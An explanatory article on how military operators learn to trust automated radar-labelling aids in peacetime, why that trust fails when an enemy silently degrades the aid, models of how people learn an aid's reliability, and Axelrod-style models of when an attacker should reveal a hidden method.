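# Operator trust learned in peacetime and the sudden loss of an aid's reliability under wartime attack

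## What operators learn about an aid in peacetime and what an attack changes

Many military operators use automated aids that present a detection, label or recommendation, which the operator may accept or reject. Operators learn how good an aid is mostly in peacetime, from training and exercises. In war, an enemy has every reason to make the aid fail and may have prepared the means years before. How soon operators notice the failure, and how badly they perform until then, are questions for both human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, and electronic warfare, the contest over radar, radio and other signals.

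In a hypothetical example, an aid labels radar tracks (the moving objects that a radar follows) as hostile or not hostile. In exercises, umpires checked 200 of its labels and found 190 right, or 95%. The operator, using the radar picture alone, is right 80% of the time. When war begins, the enemy attacks the aid, and from then on half its labels are wrong, but the display looks the same. An operator who still accepts every label now gets 50 tracks in 100 right, and would get 80 right by switching the aid off. The example separates the three quantities that matter: the aid's accuracy before the attack, its accuracy now, and the operator's accuracy without it.

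Many operators would do something between accepting everything and ignoring the aid. Suppose one accepts the label unchecked on nine tracks in ten and judges the remaining one alone. In the exercises that operator is right on 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 93.5% of tracks. Under attack the same habit yields 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53%. Becoming somewhat more careful does not repair this: an operator who checks half the tracks still gets only 65%. (The sums assume that the operator picks tracks to check without any inkling of which labels are wrong. A good operator would do better than that.)

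### Trust and reliance

The 95% is the aid's reliability, the share of cases it gets right under stated conditions. The stated conditions here are those of the exercises, and the figure applies only to them.

The operator's trust in the aid is separate from that figure. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier writers had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the risky act itself. Lee and See treat these as separate steps, in which beliefs about the aid shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Reliance is the action, measured by how often the operator acts on the aid's output without checking it.

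They separate trust from reliance because other factors, including workload and self-confidence, also affect reliance. In experiments they review, people tended to choose manual control when they were confident in themselves and doubted the machine, and to choose the machine when the reverse was true. An operator with forty tracks on the screen and seconds for each may accept labels he or she no longer believes. So a crew can lose trust in an attacked aid and still rely on it, and measuring trust alone will not show whether the attack is still doing damage.

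Trust is calibrated when it matches what the aid can do. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) defines this strictly, as an exact correspondence between a user's trust and the system's actual performance. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. For behaviour, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call relying on automation too much misuse, and relying on it too little disuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The radar operator loses 15 tracks in 100 through complete disuse in the exercises, and 30 in 100 through complete misuse under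 attack.

An operator with calibrated trust in an aid that is right 95% of the time should still accept all of its labels if he or she is less accurate than the aid and cannot tell which labels are wrong. Lee and See report a related argument by Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators watch machines, that checking only occasionally can be the best balance between the effort of looking and the chance of a fault. Exercises therefore push a sensible operator towards full reliance, and laziness is not needed to explain the misuse that follows in war. The operator's trust was calibrated until the attack made the aid less reliable, and it then became overtrust without any change in the operator.

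Lee and See describe appropriate trust in terms of resolution and specificity as well as calibration. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely it follows a particular function of the aid or a particular moment. An operator with high specificity might trust the aid over open sea and doubt it near a coast, or trust it at noon and doubt it at one o'clock. Against an enemy, adjusting trust from moment to moment matters most, because a fixed opinion of the aid, however accurate on average, will be out of date when the attack starts.

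### False alarms and misses

An aid that sorts tracks can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a hostile label on a track that is not hostile, and a miss is a harmless label on a hostile track. The 95% figure doesn't show how many errors were of each kind. If 20 of the 200 exercise tracks were hostile, an aid that missed 10 of them and raised no false alarms would score 95%, and so would an aid that caught all 20 but labelled 10 harmless tracks hostile. An aid that never labelled anything hostile would score 90%.

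The two 95% aids call for different habits. When the aid is prone to misses, every hostile label is correct, so the operator should spend any spare attention on tracks the aid passed as harmless. When it is prone to false alarms, every harmless label is correct but one hostile label in three is wrong, so hostile labels deserve a second look before anyone fires. Alarm researchers such as Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, use "compliance" for the tendency to act when an alert sounds and "reliance" for the tendency to hold off when there is none. Lee and See use "reliance" more broadly, to cover both.

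People's compliance with an aid's alarms and their reliance on its silence are less separate than they logically should be. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students hold a moving target steady with a joystick while they checked a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for faults. Half of all trials contained a fault. One group had no aid and one had a perfect aid. The other two had aids that were right on 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. One of these aids gave 32 false alarms and no misses, and the other gave 32 misses and no false alarms.

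The students with the miss-prone aid behaved much as logic would suggest. They answered its rare alerts as quickly as the group with the perfect aid did (0.37 seconds against 0.41), since those alerts were always right, and watched the gauge when there was no alert. False alarms impaired performance more broadly. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to genuine alerts. They also tracked the target worse than the perfect-aid group during quiet periods, when they could safely have ignored the gauge because their aid never missed a fault. They detected faults less well than the students who had no aid, whereas the miss-prone group did not differ reliably from the unaided one. In an earlier experiment, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone and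 similarly found that frequent false alarms drew their gaze to the raw data and away from other tasks, though the study was too small to be conclusive.

Dixon and colleagues offer salience as one explanation. An operator who looks into a false alarm sees the error at once and may conclude that the aid is bad in general. A miss gives the operator no alarm to look into, so they may learn of it late or never.

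Their own experiment made misses unusually easy to learn about. The students were told in advance which kind of error to expect, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial. With that help, they left only about 5% of the aid's misses uncorrected. A radar crew under attack gets neither form of help, so the experiment probably understates how long wartime misses can go unnoticed. With about eight students in each group, it also gives only weak support for exact effect sizes. An enemy choosing which error to cause could force false alarms, which waste the crew's time and discredit the aid but also show the crew that something is wrong. Forcing misses would let the attacker through without changing the crew's opinion of the aid.

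### Where the peacetime belief comes from

Operators form their beliefs about an aid from the maker's quoted figure, their instructors, their own exercises and their colleagues. Lee and See sort this information into performance (what the machine does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Makers' figures and exercise scores are information about performance. Good instruction adds process and purpose, which can create trust before any track record exists. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read about an automatic controller's purpose began with a high level of trust in it.

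Talk among colleagues can also change how operators respond to an aid. People respond more slowly to a warning system that has given false alarms, but Lee and See cite an experiment in which gossip that understated the false alarm rate cancelled this slowing, even though participants could observe the system for themselves.

According to Lee and See, trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and fragile when it rests on one. In ordinary work that stability is an advantage, because one bad day does not lead people to abandon a good machine, but in an attack it is a disadvantage. The radar operator's sources of trust look independent but mostly are not. The maker tested the aid on signals available in peacetime, the instructors repeat the maker's account, the exercises use friendly aircraft to play the enemy, and the colleagues took part in the same exercises. All of this evidence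 comes from conditions in which nobody was seriously trying to defeat the aid, so the sources' agreement adds little to what any one of them shows about war.

Exercises also give crews outcome feedback, because umpires know which aircraft were playing the enemy and can tell the crew afterwards which labels were right. The figure of 190 in 200 depends on this feedback. In combat, the crew may learn the truth about a track hours later or not at all. Relying on the aid further reduces the evidence they see. Lee and See note that people monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

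### What makes an attack different

Machines fail even when no enemy attacks them. Lee and See divide such failures into acute ones, after which the machine returns to its former capability (a worn part that someone replaces), and chronic ones, which last (a software bug). Trust dips and recovers after an acute failure, but after a chronic one it falls until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. Operators can tolerate faults they can learn to predict. In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results hurt trust more than a large constant error, and people kept using a faulty machine when they knew about the fault beforehand. For example, a crew whose aid does badly in heavy rain can learn to check its labels when it rains.

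An attack has no such regularity unless the enemy is careless. It can take the aid from 95% to 50% between one track and the next, without a slow decline that might make the operator suspicious. It can also be selective, which makes the aid's average reliability a poor guide. Suppose the enemy defeats the aid only on the 20 hostile tracks among the earlier 200. The aid is still right on 95% of the other 180, or 171 tracks, so its overall reliability is 85.5%. That is better than the operator's own 80%, and a crew that compared the two averages would keep the aid switched on. Yet the aid is wrong on every hostile track, and an unaided operator might have caught 16 of them.

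The enemy also chooses when to attack, and this does the most harm to what operators learned in peacetime. Past cases predict future ones if the same process produces both. Rain interferes with radar regardless of how much the crew trusts it, but an enemy can wait until the crew relies on it heavily and an attack would gain more. A clean record over years of exercises is therefore what one would expect whether no enemy can defeat the aid or an enemy can and is waiting. Armed forces similarly hold back wartime reserve modes, which are ways of operating their own equipment that they keep secret until war.

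Most of the means of attack are old. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, spoofing replaces a true signal with a false one, and a decoy is an object built to look like a real target to a sensor. Crews can often recognize jamming because they see a screen full of noise and know to distrust it. When spoofing succeeds, the aid keeps working normally on false input. This causes silent degradation, a fall in reliability without any warning to the operator.

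Knowing why an aid has failed would help operators. *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (Bisantz and Seong, 2000) reports an experiment on how the cause of an aid's failure affects trust and use. Lee and See cite Bisantz and Seong for the finding that sabotage affects trust differently from hardware or software faults, and suggest that some systems should help people tell enemy action from undirected variation. A crew that has seen three odd labels in an hour usually has no such help, and a fault, bad weather and an attack may all look alike.

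Direct evidence on operators under attack is scarce, so most of what researchers know comes from related cases. Mathematical models describe how a person might update a belief about an aid's reliability and when an enemy does best to reveal a hidden method, but their precise assumptions may not hold for real crews. Much of the laboratory work uses aids with a constant error rate, which lets researchers estimate the break-even reliability, below which operators do worse with an aid than without it. Other experiments lower the reliability partway through, and a smaller number include a deliberate attack on the aid. Wartime records cover real enemies and real stakes, but they come from single episodes that investigators reconstructed afterwards, often without the operators' own view of the aid. Exercises and tests can expose trained crews to a deliberate attack, but only with methods that their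 own side knows about and is willing to show.

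## Models of how people learn an aid's reliability

In the radar example, the aid's reliability falls from 95% to 50% under attack, and the operator alone is right on 80% of tracks. The operator should stop relying on the aid once they estimate its reliability at less than 80%. How long that takes depends on how many outcomes they see, where an outcome is a case in which they learn whether the aid's label was right. Psychologists have several models of how people learn a probability from successes and failures, and for this example the models' predictions range from a handful of outcomes to a hundred.

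Comparing the estimate of the aid's reliability with the operator's own accuracy is a simplification, though it fits the evidence that people weigh trust in a machine against confidence in themselves. The calculations below assume that operators know their own accuracy is 80% and accept every label until the estimate falls below that. The learners' formulas mostly follow *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland et al., 2024), which fitted a set of such models to people's judgements of an aid.

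### Counting every case equally

The simplest learner assumes that the aid has one fixed reliability and keeps a tally. The belief is a beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over every possible reliability from 0 to 1, and its average is the operator's estimate:

estimate = (p + right) / (p + q + right + wrong)

Here "right" and "wrong" are the numbers of correct and incorrect labels seen so far, and p and q stand for whatever the operator believed before seeing any. If p and q are small, the 190 correct labels in 200 give an estimate of 95%. After n more outcomes under attack the expected estimate is (190 + 0.5n) / (200 + n), which falls below 80% only when n passes 100. (Setting p and q to 1, which treats all reliabilities as equally likely at the start, gives 98.)

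Over those 100 tracks the operator accepts about 50 wrong labels and would have made about 20 errors alone, so the delay adds about 30 errors. A milder attack doesn't reduce that number. If the aid's reliability falls to 70%, the same formula gives a delay of 300 outcomes, with 10 extra errors in every 100 tracks, or 30 in all. The aid had given the operator 15 extra correct tracks per 100 over 200 exercise cases, also 30 in all, so this learner keeps relying on it until the extra wartime errors have cancelled the whole gain.

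A longer peacetime record therefore delays the operator's response. An operator with 2,000 exercise outcomes at 95% would need 1,000 wartime outcomes at 50% before giving up on the aid. The operator's reasoning would be correct if the aid's reliability never changed.

### Moving the estimate by a fraction of each error

A delta-rule learner keeps no tally. After each outcome the learner moves the estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

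new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. At α = 0.1, one wrong label lowers an estimate of 95% to 85.5%, and one right label would instead raise it to 95.5%.

The rule computes a weighted average of past outcomes that gives less weight to older ones. At a learning rate of 0.1, about half the weight is on the last seven outcomes, and at 0.02, about half is on the last 34. Even at the slower rate, the first of 200 exercises has almost no weight by the last, so the length of the peacetime record hardly matters.

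Under attack, the estimate after n outcomes averages 0.5 + 0.45 × (1 − α)^n. This average falls below 80% after 4 outcomes when α is 0.1, after 8 when α is 0.05 and after 21 when α is 0.02. An individual operator's estimate may fall below 80% earlier or later, depending on chance.

An operator who learns fast can mistake a chance run of errors for an attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, two wrong labels in a row lower the estimate from 95% to 77%, and the operator drops a sound aid. An aid that is right 95% of the time makes two errors in a row about once in 400 tracks. After 14 or more right labels in a row, the estimate has risen to nearly 99%, and the operator drops the aid only after a third error. At a rate of 0.05 the operator would drop the aid after four wrong labels in a row, and at 0.02 after nine. Even without such runs, the estimate for an unchanged 95% aid fluctuates, with a standard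 deviation of about 5 percentage points at a rate of 0.1 and about 2 at 0.02.

The harm from a false alarm of this kind depends on what the operator does next. If the operator ignores the aid's labels but still finds out whether they were right, two right labels bring the estimate back above 80% and very little is lost. An operator who switches the aid off gets no more outcomes that could correct the mistaken belief, so the loss of 15 tracks in 100 continues.

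People also appear to adjust their trust more after an aid gives wrong advice than after it gives right advice. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) had 75 adults pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and rate their trust in it from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. Wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9. The fall was smaller (3.7 against 5.0) when a person who had first chosen correctly ignored the wrong advice and got the answer right. An attack may therefore damage trust less if the errors it causes do no visible harm.

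A delta rule can include this asymmetry by using a larger α for wrong labels than for right ones. If errors count three times as much, the operator's estimate settles at about 86% for a 95% aid, so it needs to drop much less when the attack comes. But it settles at 75% for a 90% aid, so the operator would refuse to use a machine more accurate than he or she is. The participants' final trust ratings averaged 57, 74 and 82 for the three aids, below the true reliability each time, though a trust rating is not the same as an estimate of accuracy.

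### Learning at two speeds, or starting again

The two-kernel delta rule is meant to combine steadiness with speed. The learner keeps two estimates that start from the same value and follow the delta rule, one with a low learning rate (α-slow) and one with a high learning rate (α-fast). The learner normally uses the slow estimate, but takes a difference of more than a threshold T between the two as a sign that something has changed and switches to the fast one.

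Strickland et al. obtained average values close to α-slow = 0.03, α-fast = 0.35 and T = 0.30 for one group of people. If both estimates start at 95%, one wrong label lowers the slow estimate to 92% and the fast one to 62%. The gap is just over 30 points, so the operator now believes the aid is 62% reliable. If the next label is right, the fast estimate rises to 75%, the gap falls below 30 points, and the operator's belief returns to 92%.

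The other groups' average values lead to much the same behaviour. For all eight groups, one or two wrong labels in a row are enough to push a 95% estimate below 80%, and a single right label afterwards returns it to somewhere between 88% and 94%. This matters for an attacked aid that is still right half the time, since it keeps supplying the right labels that restore belief. The distrust becomes lasting only when the slow estimate itself has fallen below 80%, which takes between 10 and 41 outcomes on average at the fitted slow rates. (Average parameters do not describe any particular person, so these sums illustrate the mechanism and do not predict an individual.)

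The change-point model works differently. Gallistel and colleagues devised it to explain why people in some experiments leave an estimate alone for long stretches and then move it in a jump, and Strickland et al. call it the "if it ain't broke" model, after the saying. The learner holds an estimate and tests after each outcome whether the recent evidence against it exceeds a threshold T1. If it does, a second test asks whether the evidence for a change exceeds a threshold T2. If so, the learner marks a change point and from then on counts only what came after it:

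estimate = (p + right since the change) / (p + q + right since the change + wrong since the change)

If the second test fails, the learner reconsiders the last change point and may delete it.

If an operator expects an aid to be 95% reliable and sees three right and three wrong labels, those six outcomes are about 146 times as likely from a 50% aid as from a 95% one. An operator who concludes that the aid's reliability has changed, and correctly identifies when, disregards the 200 exercises and lowers the estimate from 95% to 50% in one step. However, the model's learner also keeps a running estimate of how often change points occur, and years of exercises without one push that estimate towards zero. An operator who thinks changes almost never happen can reasonably require stronger evidence than 146 to 1.

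Researchers disagree on whether people learn in jumps. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, asked people to track the changing share of blue rings in a box over 2,000 draws. In their first experiment, they did not tell participants whether the contents could change, and the average guess was wrong by 25 to 33 percentage points, much worse than in earlier studies. In a second experiment, they varied this information and the effort needed to enter a new estimate. According to the Psychonomic Society's summary of the paper, *Probability estimation*, people matched the accuracy of earlier studies only when they knew that the contents would change and had to make an effort to alter the estimate. People who knew about the changes also revised their estimates more often.

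*Perception of Probabilities which are Subject to Change*, a thesis, reports that people who had to enter a new estimate each time, without seeing their previous answer, still repeated the same figure over long runs. The jumps in estimates are therefore probably not just a result of how some experiments collected answers. The result about information may be more useful for military training, because a crew that thinks an aid's reliability is fixed has little reason to look for a change. However, this is an inference from experiments with students and coloured rings.

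### A statistical benchmark

None of these learners is meant to be ideal. The cumulative-sum test, a standard statistical tool for detecting a change as fast as possible for a given rate of false alarms, gives a fair estimate of how much an operator could learn from the outcomes by using them well. Each outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability with a 50% aid divided by its probability with a 95% aid. A wrong label scores ln(0.50/0.05) = +2.30, and a right one scores ln(0.50/0.95) = −0.64. The test adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here ln 100 (about 4.61).

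Under attack the score rises by an average of 0.83 per outcome (half of 2.30 minus half of 0.64), so the total reaches the threshold after about six outcomes. Two wrong labels in a row reach it exactly, as they do for the delta-rule learner at 0.1. With a sound aid the test gives a false alarm roughly once in 370 outcomes. Raising the threshold to ln 1000 makes false alarms much rarer and adds only about three outcomes to the delay.

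The benchmark assumes from the start that the aid's reliability will fall to 50%, which no crew can know in advance. If the enemy lowers it to 70% instead, a test set for 70% needs about 14 outcomes.

| Learner | Outcomes needed if the aid falls to 50% | Outcomes needed if it falls to 70% | Wrong labels in a row that make the operator drop a sound 95% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts all cases equally (200 exercises) | 100 | 300 | 38 |
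| Delta rule, rate 0.02 | 21 | 46 | 9 |
| Delta rule, rate 0.05 | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| Delta rule, rate 0.1 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Cumulative-sum test, threshold ln 100 | 6 | 14 | 2 (test set for 50%) |

The rows for the delta rule at 0.1 and the benchmark test measure slightly different things, although the delta rule seems to do better. The delta-rule figure is the point at which the average estimate crosses 80%, while the test's figure is the typical wait for an alarm. A fast delta-rule learner also changes his or her mind again after a couple of correct labels.

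### When most outcomes stay unknown

These figures count outcomes, and in combat a crew may learn only some of them. If the operator finds out the truth about one track in five, each learner needs five times as many tracks. The equal-counting learner then needs about 500 tracks, the delta-rule learner about 20, 40 or 105 depending on the learning rate, and the cumulative-sum test about 30. At a learning rate of 0.02, the operator accepts about 52 wrong labels before giving up on the aid, compared with about 21 errors if the operator had worked alone.

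Multiplying by five optimistically assumes that the known outcomes are a fair sample and that the operator learns nothing from the rest. An operator may well count a label as right when nothing contradicts it. If four labels in five are counted as right by default and half of the remaining fifth are truly right, the aid appears to be right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time. That is above 80%, so neither the equal-counting learner nor a slow delta-rule learner would ever stop relying on it. A crew that hears about a track only when something has gone wrong will instead think the aid is worse than it is.

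Experiments with conversational AI advisers suggest that people can fail to learn an adviser's reliability without feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance to the quality of the advice only when the researchers told them the correct answers. Otherwise, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded people as well as one that had always been right. The experiments used arguments about factual claims. The effect may be weaker for radar crews, who can compare an aid's label with raw data. According to work by Lu and Yin cited in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), people with limited performance feedback fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on the machine too much or too little.

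### When the enemy chooses the cases

The attack considered so far degrades the aid equally on all tracks. The selective attack in the earlier example ruins its performance only on the tenth of tracks that are hostile, which leaves its overall reliability at 85.5%. An operator who learns only the overall figure will settle on that estimate and, because it is above the operator's own 80% reliability, will keep relying on the aid indefinitely.

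Seeing more outcomes does not help, since the estimate is correct. A fast delta-rule learner's estimate will fall below the operator's own 80% fairly often, because at a learning rate of 0.1 it varies by about 8 points either way, but the learner will soon return to the aid. The aid's overall reliability stays above 80% as long as the attack spoils less than 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 16%, of all cases. The more the aid outperforms the operator in peacetime, the larger that share becomes.

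The cumulative-sum test does little better here. When it is set to detect a fall to 50%, its scores average below zero, so it raises an alarm only by chance. A test set to detect a fall from 95% to exactly 85.5% would need about 72 outcomes, or 360 tracks if the crew learns one outcome in five. Even then, it could show only that the aid has become somewhat worse while still outperforming the operator.

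To detect this attack, the operator has to keep separate records for different kinds of track, and detection depends on how the tracks are grouped. In every 200 tracks, the aid labels all 20 hostile ones harmless and 9 of the 180 others hostile, since it is still wrong on 5% of those. An operator who keeps one record per label finds that hostile labels are always wrong. But 171 of the 191 harmless labels, or 89.5%, are right, so the operator keeps trusting harmless labels, including those given to hostile tracks.

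A record sorted by what the tracks turned out to be works far better. In the exercises the aid might have been right on 19 of 20 hostile tracks. After the attack, an equal-counting learner with that short record needs only four more hostile tracks, and a delta-rule learner at 0.1 needs two. If one track in ten is hostile, the first learner needs 40 tracks in all and the second needs 20, or 200 and 100 if the crew learns only one outcome in five. But the crew must guess in advance which distinction the enemy will exploit, and the enemy could choose a narrower one, such as hostile aircraft approaching from one direction.

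### What people did when researchers fitted the models

Strickland et al. fitted seven learning models and a no-learning baseline to the judgements of 240 people. The data came from three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, in which students classified ships with an automated adviser whose reliability could change without warning. After each ship, the students learned whether the adviser had been right, then estimated the probability that its next answer would be right.

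Besides the four learners described above, the set included three models in which people draw on remembered cases. In the first, a person recalls a single past case, most often a recent one. In the second, the person goes by either the latest case or the average of all cases. In the third, the person looks for past moments when the last few outcomes followed the same pattern as now and recalls what came next. Strickland et al. compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. They added up the scores of everyone in a group.

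The two-kernel delta rule performed best in seven of the eight groups and second best in the other, where one person's unusual answers decided the result. The ordinary delta rule usually came next, but no single learning rate could reproduce both the strong reaction to the latest outcome and the slower drift towards the true reliability. The equal-counting learner did badly, and in two groups (one whose aid never changed, and one whose aid fell only from 90% to 70% for a time) it scored worse than the no-learning baseline.

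Strickland et al. infer from the strong reaction to recent outcomes that people who learn this way could adapt quickly to an adversarial attack, even after long good experience with an aid, whereas people who counted every case equally would be an inherent vulnerability. The conclusion is fair as a comparison of the two models, but it is based on the average person, and individuals differed a great deal.

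For 83% of the participants, one model fit clearly better than the others. Within that group, the two-kernel rule best described about a third, the ordinary delta rule and the change-point model about 15% each, and equal counting about 2%. About a fifth were best described as not learning at all. The shares within the group are calculated from the percentages reported for each condition.

The share of non-learners was larger when the aid's reliability fell less. It was 4% in the group whose aid fell from 90% to 30%, 26% where it fell to 50%, and 47% where it fell to 70%. Each group had only about 20 to 25 people, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the trend is plausible because small drops are hard to notice. An enemy might prefer small drops for that reason. All three groups had also been told at the start that the aid had a record of 90%, much as a crew is told the maker's figure,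 and some people may have kept believing it.

Strickland et al. suggest that some of these people may not have been trying to learn, which would make them poor stand-ins for a radar crew. However, such people are not unique to this data. *Learning to Trust* (2026), which models how people learn how reliable an AI's stated confidence is, also separates learners from non-learners. At first, its participants assumed the AI was right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence.

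The fits leave much uncertain about trained crews. The students saw at most 160 outcomes each, while an operator may have seen thousands. Strickland et al. expect experienced operators to be surer of their estimates and so less willing to put effort into revising them until something conspicuous happens. That behavior would be closer to the change-point model. The students also had only one task. An operator with several may stop tracking the aid when busy and rely on an old estimate, and an attack is likely to come at a busy time.

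The learning rates may be too high for a crew, because people tend to learn faster where things change often. In most of these experiments the adviser's reliability changed within about an hour, while a crew whose aid has behaved the same way for years has good reason to learn slowly. The students also got an answer and a request for a new estimate after every case, which must have kept their attention on the adviser's reliability.

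Strickland et al. modelled what people believed about the aid, not whether they accepted its advice, so it remains an assumption that a falling estimate of its reliability changes their behaviour. The aid's errors were also unrelated to the features of the ships, so the fits do not show how people learn that an aid fails on one kind of target, as a crew would have to under a selective attack.

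## Models of when an enemy reveals an attack

The learners in the last section weight old outcomes differently, but all of them use past outcomes to predict future ones. An enemy who has found a way to defeat the radar operator's aid can make those predictions wrong by holding the method back until later. How long the enemy should wait depends on what it could gain by attacking today, what it might gain later, and whether the method will still work by then.

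### Waiting for the stakes to rise

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) treated double agents, cracked codes, new weapons and sudden changes in standard operating procedures as versions of one problem. Each can surprise an opponent, but each use risks revealing the means of surprise, so the owner has to decide whether the occasion is worth that risk. Under Axelrod's assumptions, the best policy is to use the method whenever the stakes reach a certain threshold and hold it back otherwise.

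He illustrates this with a die game in which the player wins money by stopping on a roll and pays to keep waiting. The averages below match a game where stopping wins twice the roll and passing costs the amount of the roll. Always stopping at the first roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better makes $8.25, which is the best policy, and waiting for a four or better makes $8. Holding out for a six loses $3 on average, because the player pays to pass on too many lower rolls first.

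An enemy that reveals an attack only when the stakes pass a threshold leaves the aid alone on every lesser occasion, and crews learn the aid's reliability from those occasions. The enemy may hold the method back even in war. Axelrod points out that the stakes depend on how relevant the method is as well as on how important the event is, so a trick that works against tanks stays in reserve during an air battle.

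Whether a clean peacetime record is reassuring depends on the enemy's policy, which the crew does not know. Suppose the crew's intelligence staff put the chance that the enemy has a working method of attacking the aid at 30%. If such an enemy would never use it in peacetime, a clean record is equally likely with or without the method, and the figure stays at 30% however many exercises the crew completes. If such an enemy has a 10% chance of using it in any peaceful year, and the crew would notice, ten clean years cut the figure to 13%.

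### Stakes, stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the 1979 model to attacks on computers. Their attacker holds a method that may rely on one or more zero-day exploits, which are ways of using a software flaw that nobody defending the software knows about. The attacker knows the current stakes but only the odds of various stakes in future years. Two probabilities describe the method:

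- Stealth (S) is the chance that the method will still work next year if the attacker uses it now.
- Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if the attacker does not use it.

In this sense, even an attack that everyone notices has high stealth if nobody can counter it, because the attacker can repeat it. Jamming a radar with plain noise may come close to this, since it depends little on secrecy.

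The attacker picks a threshold T and uses the method whenever the stakes s are at least T. The average stakes on those occasions are G(T). A discount rate w, typically 0.9, makes a gain next year worth 90% of the same gain today. The value V of the method is then

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV

The first part covers years in which the attacker uses the method, collecting the gain and keeping whatever chance remains of using it again. The second part covers years of waiting. Solving for V gives

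V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

In one example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, with w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4. An attacker with a threshold of 3 acts in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average when acting. The numerator of V is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 and the denominator is (1 − 0.72) + 2/3 × 0.36 = 0.52, so V is 5.77. No other threshold gives a higher V, as the second column below shows. The other columns give the values Axelrod and Iliev calculated for different methods.

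| Threshold | P = 0.8, S = 0.4 | P = 0.1, S = 0.05 | P = 0.8, S = 0.1 | P = 0.8, S = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always use) | 5.47 | **3.66** | 3.85 | **9.46** |
| 2 | 5.75 | 3.52 | 4.14 | 9.39 |
| 3 | **5.77** | 3.19 | **4.29** | 8.82 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 2.68 | 4.20 | 7.69 |
| 5 | 4.58 | 1.98 | 3.74 | 5.91 |
| 6 | 2.94 | 1.09 | 2.60 | 3.39 |

The pattern follows from comparing the attacker's two choices in a single year. Using the method yields s + wSV and waiting yields wPV, so the attacker should use it when s is at least w(P − S)V. In the worked case that is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.1, so stakes of 3 are enough and stakes of 2 are not. When persistence is only 0.1, the method will probably be gone next year anyway, so the attacker should use it at once, even for stakes of 1. The same is true when stealth is nearly as high as persistence, because using the method then barely reduces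 its chance of surviving to the next year.

Waiting pays most when a few events matter far more than the rest, as they do in war. Suppose that a method would be worth 100 in a war and 1 in any year of peace, that war comes on average one year in twenty, and that P = 0.95 and S = 0.3. An enemy who saves the method for war has an asset worth 28.7. One who uses it at every opportunity has an asset worth 8.2. The rule above gives a threshold of about 17, so this enemy should pass up any peacetime opportunity worth less than about a sixth of the wartime one. (These stakes and probabilities are invented, and the sums use Axelrod and Iliev's equation.)

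Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their own vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low or moderate. In their model, the crew can take reassurance only from the passage of time, since attack methods can expire. At an annual persistence of 0.95, a method has a 60% chance of still working after ten years. That chance is the same whether the aid got 190 or 1,900 labels right in those years, and the reassurance disappears if the enemy finds new methods as the old ones expire.

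### How the crew affects the timing

Axelrod assumed that the stakes do not depend on the decision to use the method, and the 2014 model keeps stakes outside the attacker's control. In an attack on an aid, the stakes depend partly on the crew, because the enemy gains more when the crew relies more heavily on the aid. Neither model includes this effect, which gives the enemy a further reason to wait early in an aid's service life, before a good record has built up the crew's reliance.

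How fast the crew learns also matters, because an attack method stops working when operators stop believing the aid, even if no engineer has found the flaw. A crew that counts every case equally might take 100 outcomes to give up on the aid, so the enemy could use the method repeatedly, which is high stealth in the model's terms. Stealth is low if the crew gives up after four outcomes or reports the failure to every other crew.

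As the last two columns of the table show, the enemy should attack the slow crew (S = 0.7) at every opportunity, and the method is worth 9.46. The enemy should wait for stakes of 3 or more against the fast crew (S = 0.1), and the method is then worth 4.29. Learning quickly more than halves what the enemy can gain, but the crew also sees fewer low-stakes attacks and gets less practice at recognising one.

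In *CyGym* (2025), a game model of computer-network defence, the defender learns more abruptly. The defender starts with only a probability distribution over the attacker's possible hidden exploits. When the attacker first uses an exploit, the defender becomes certain which one exists, and both sides may then change strategy. This fits an attack whose traces engineers can find afterwards, but it fits silent degradation badly, since a crew may see several wrong labels without learning that anybody caused them.

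### Wartime reserve modes

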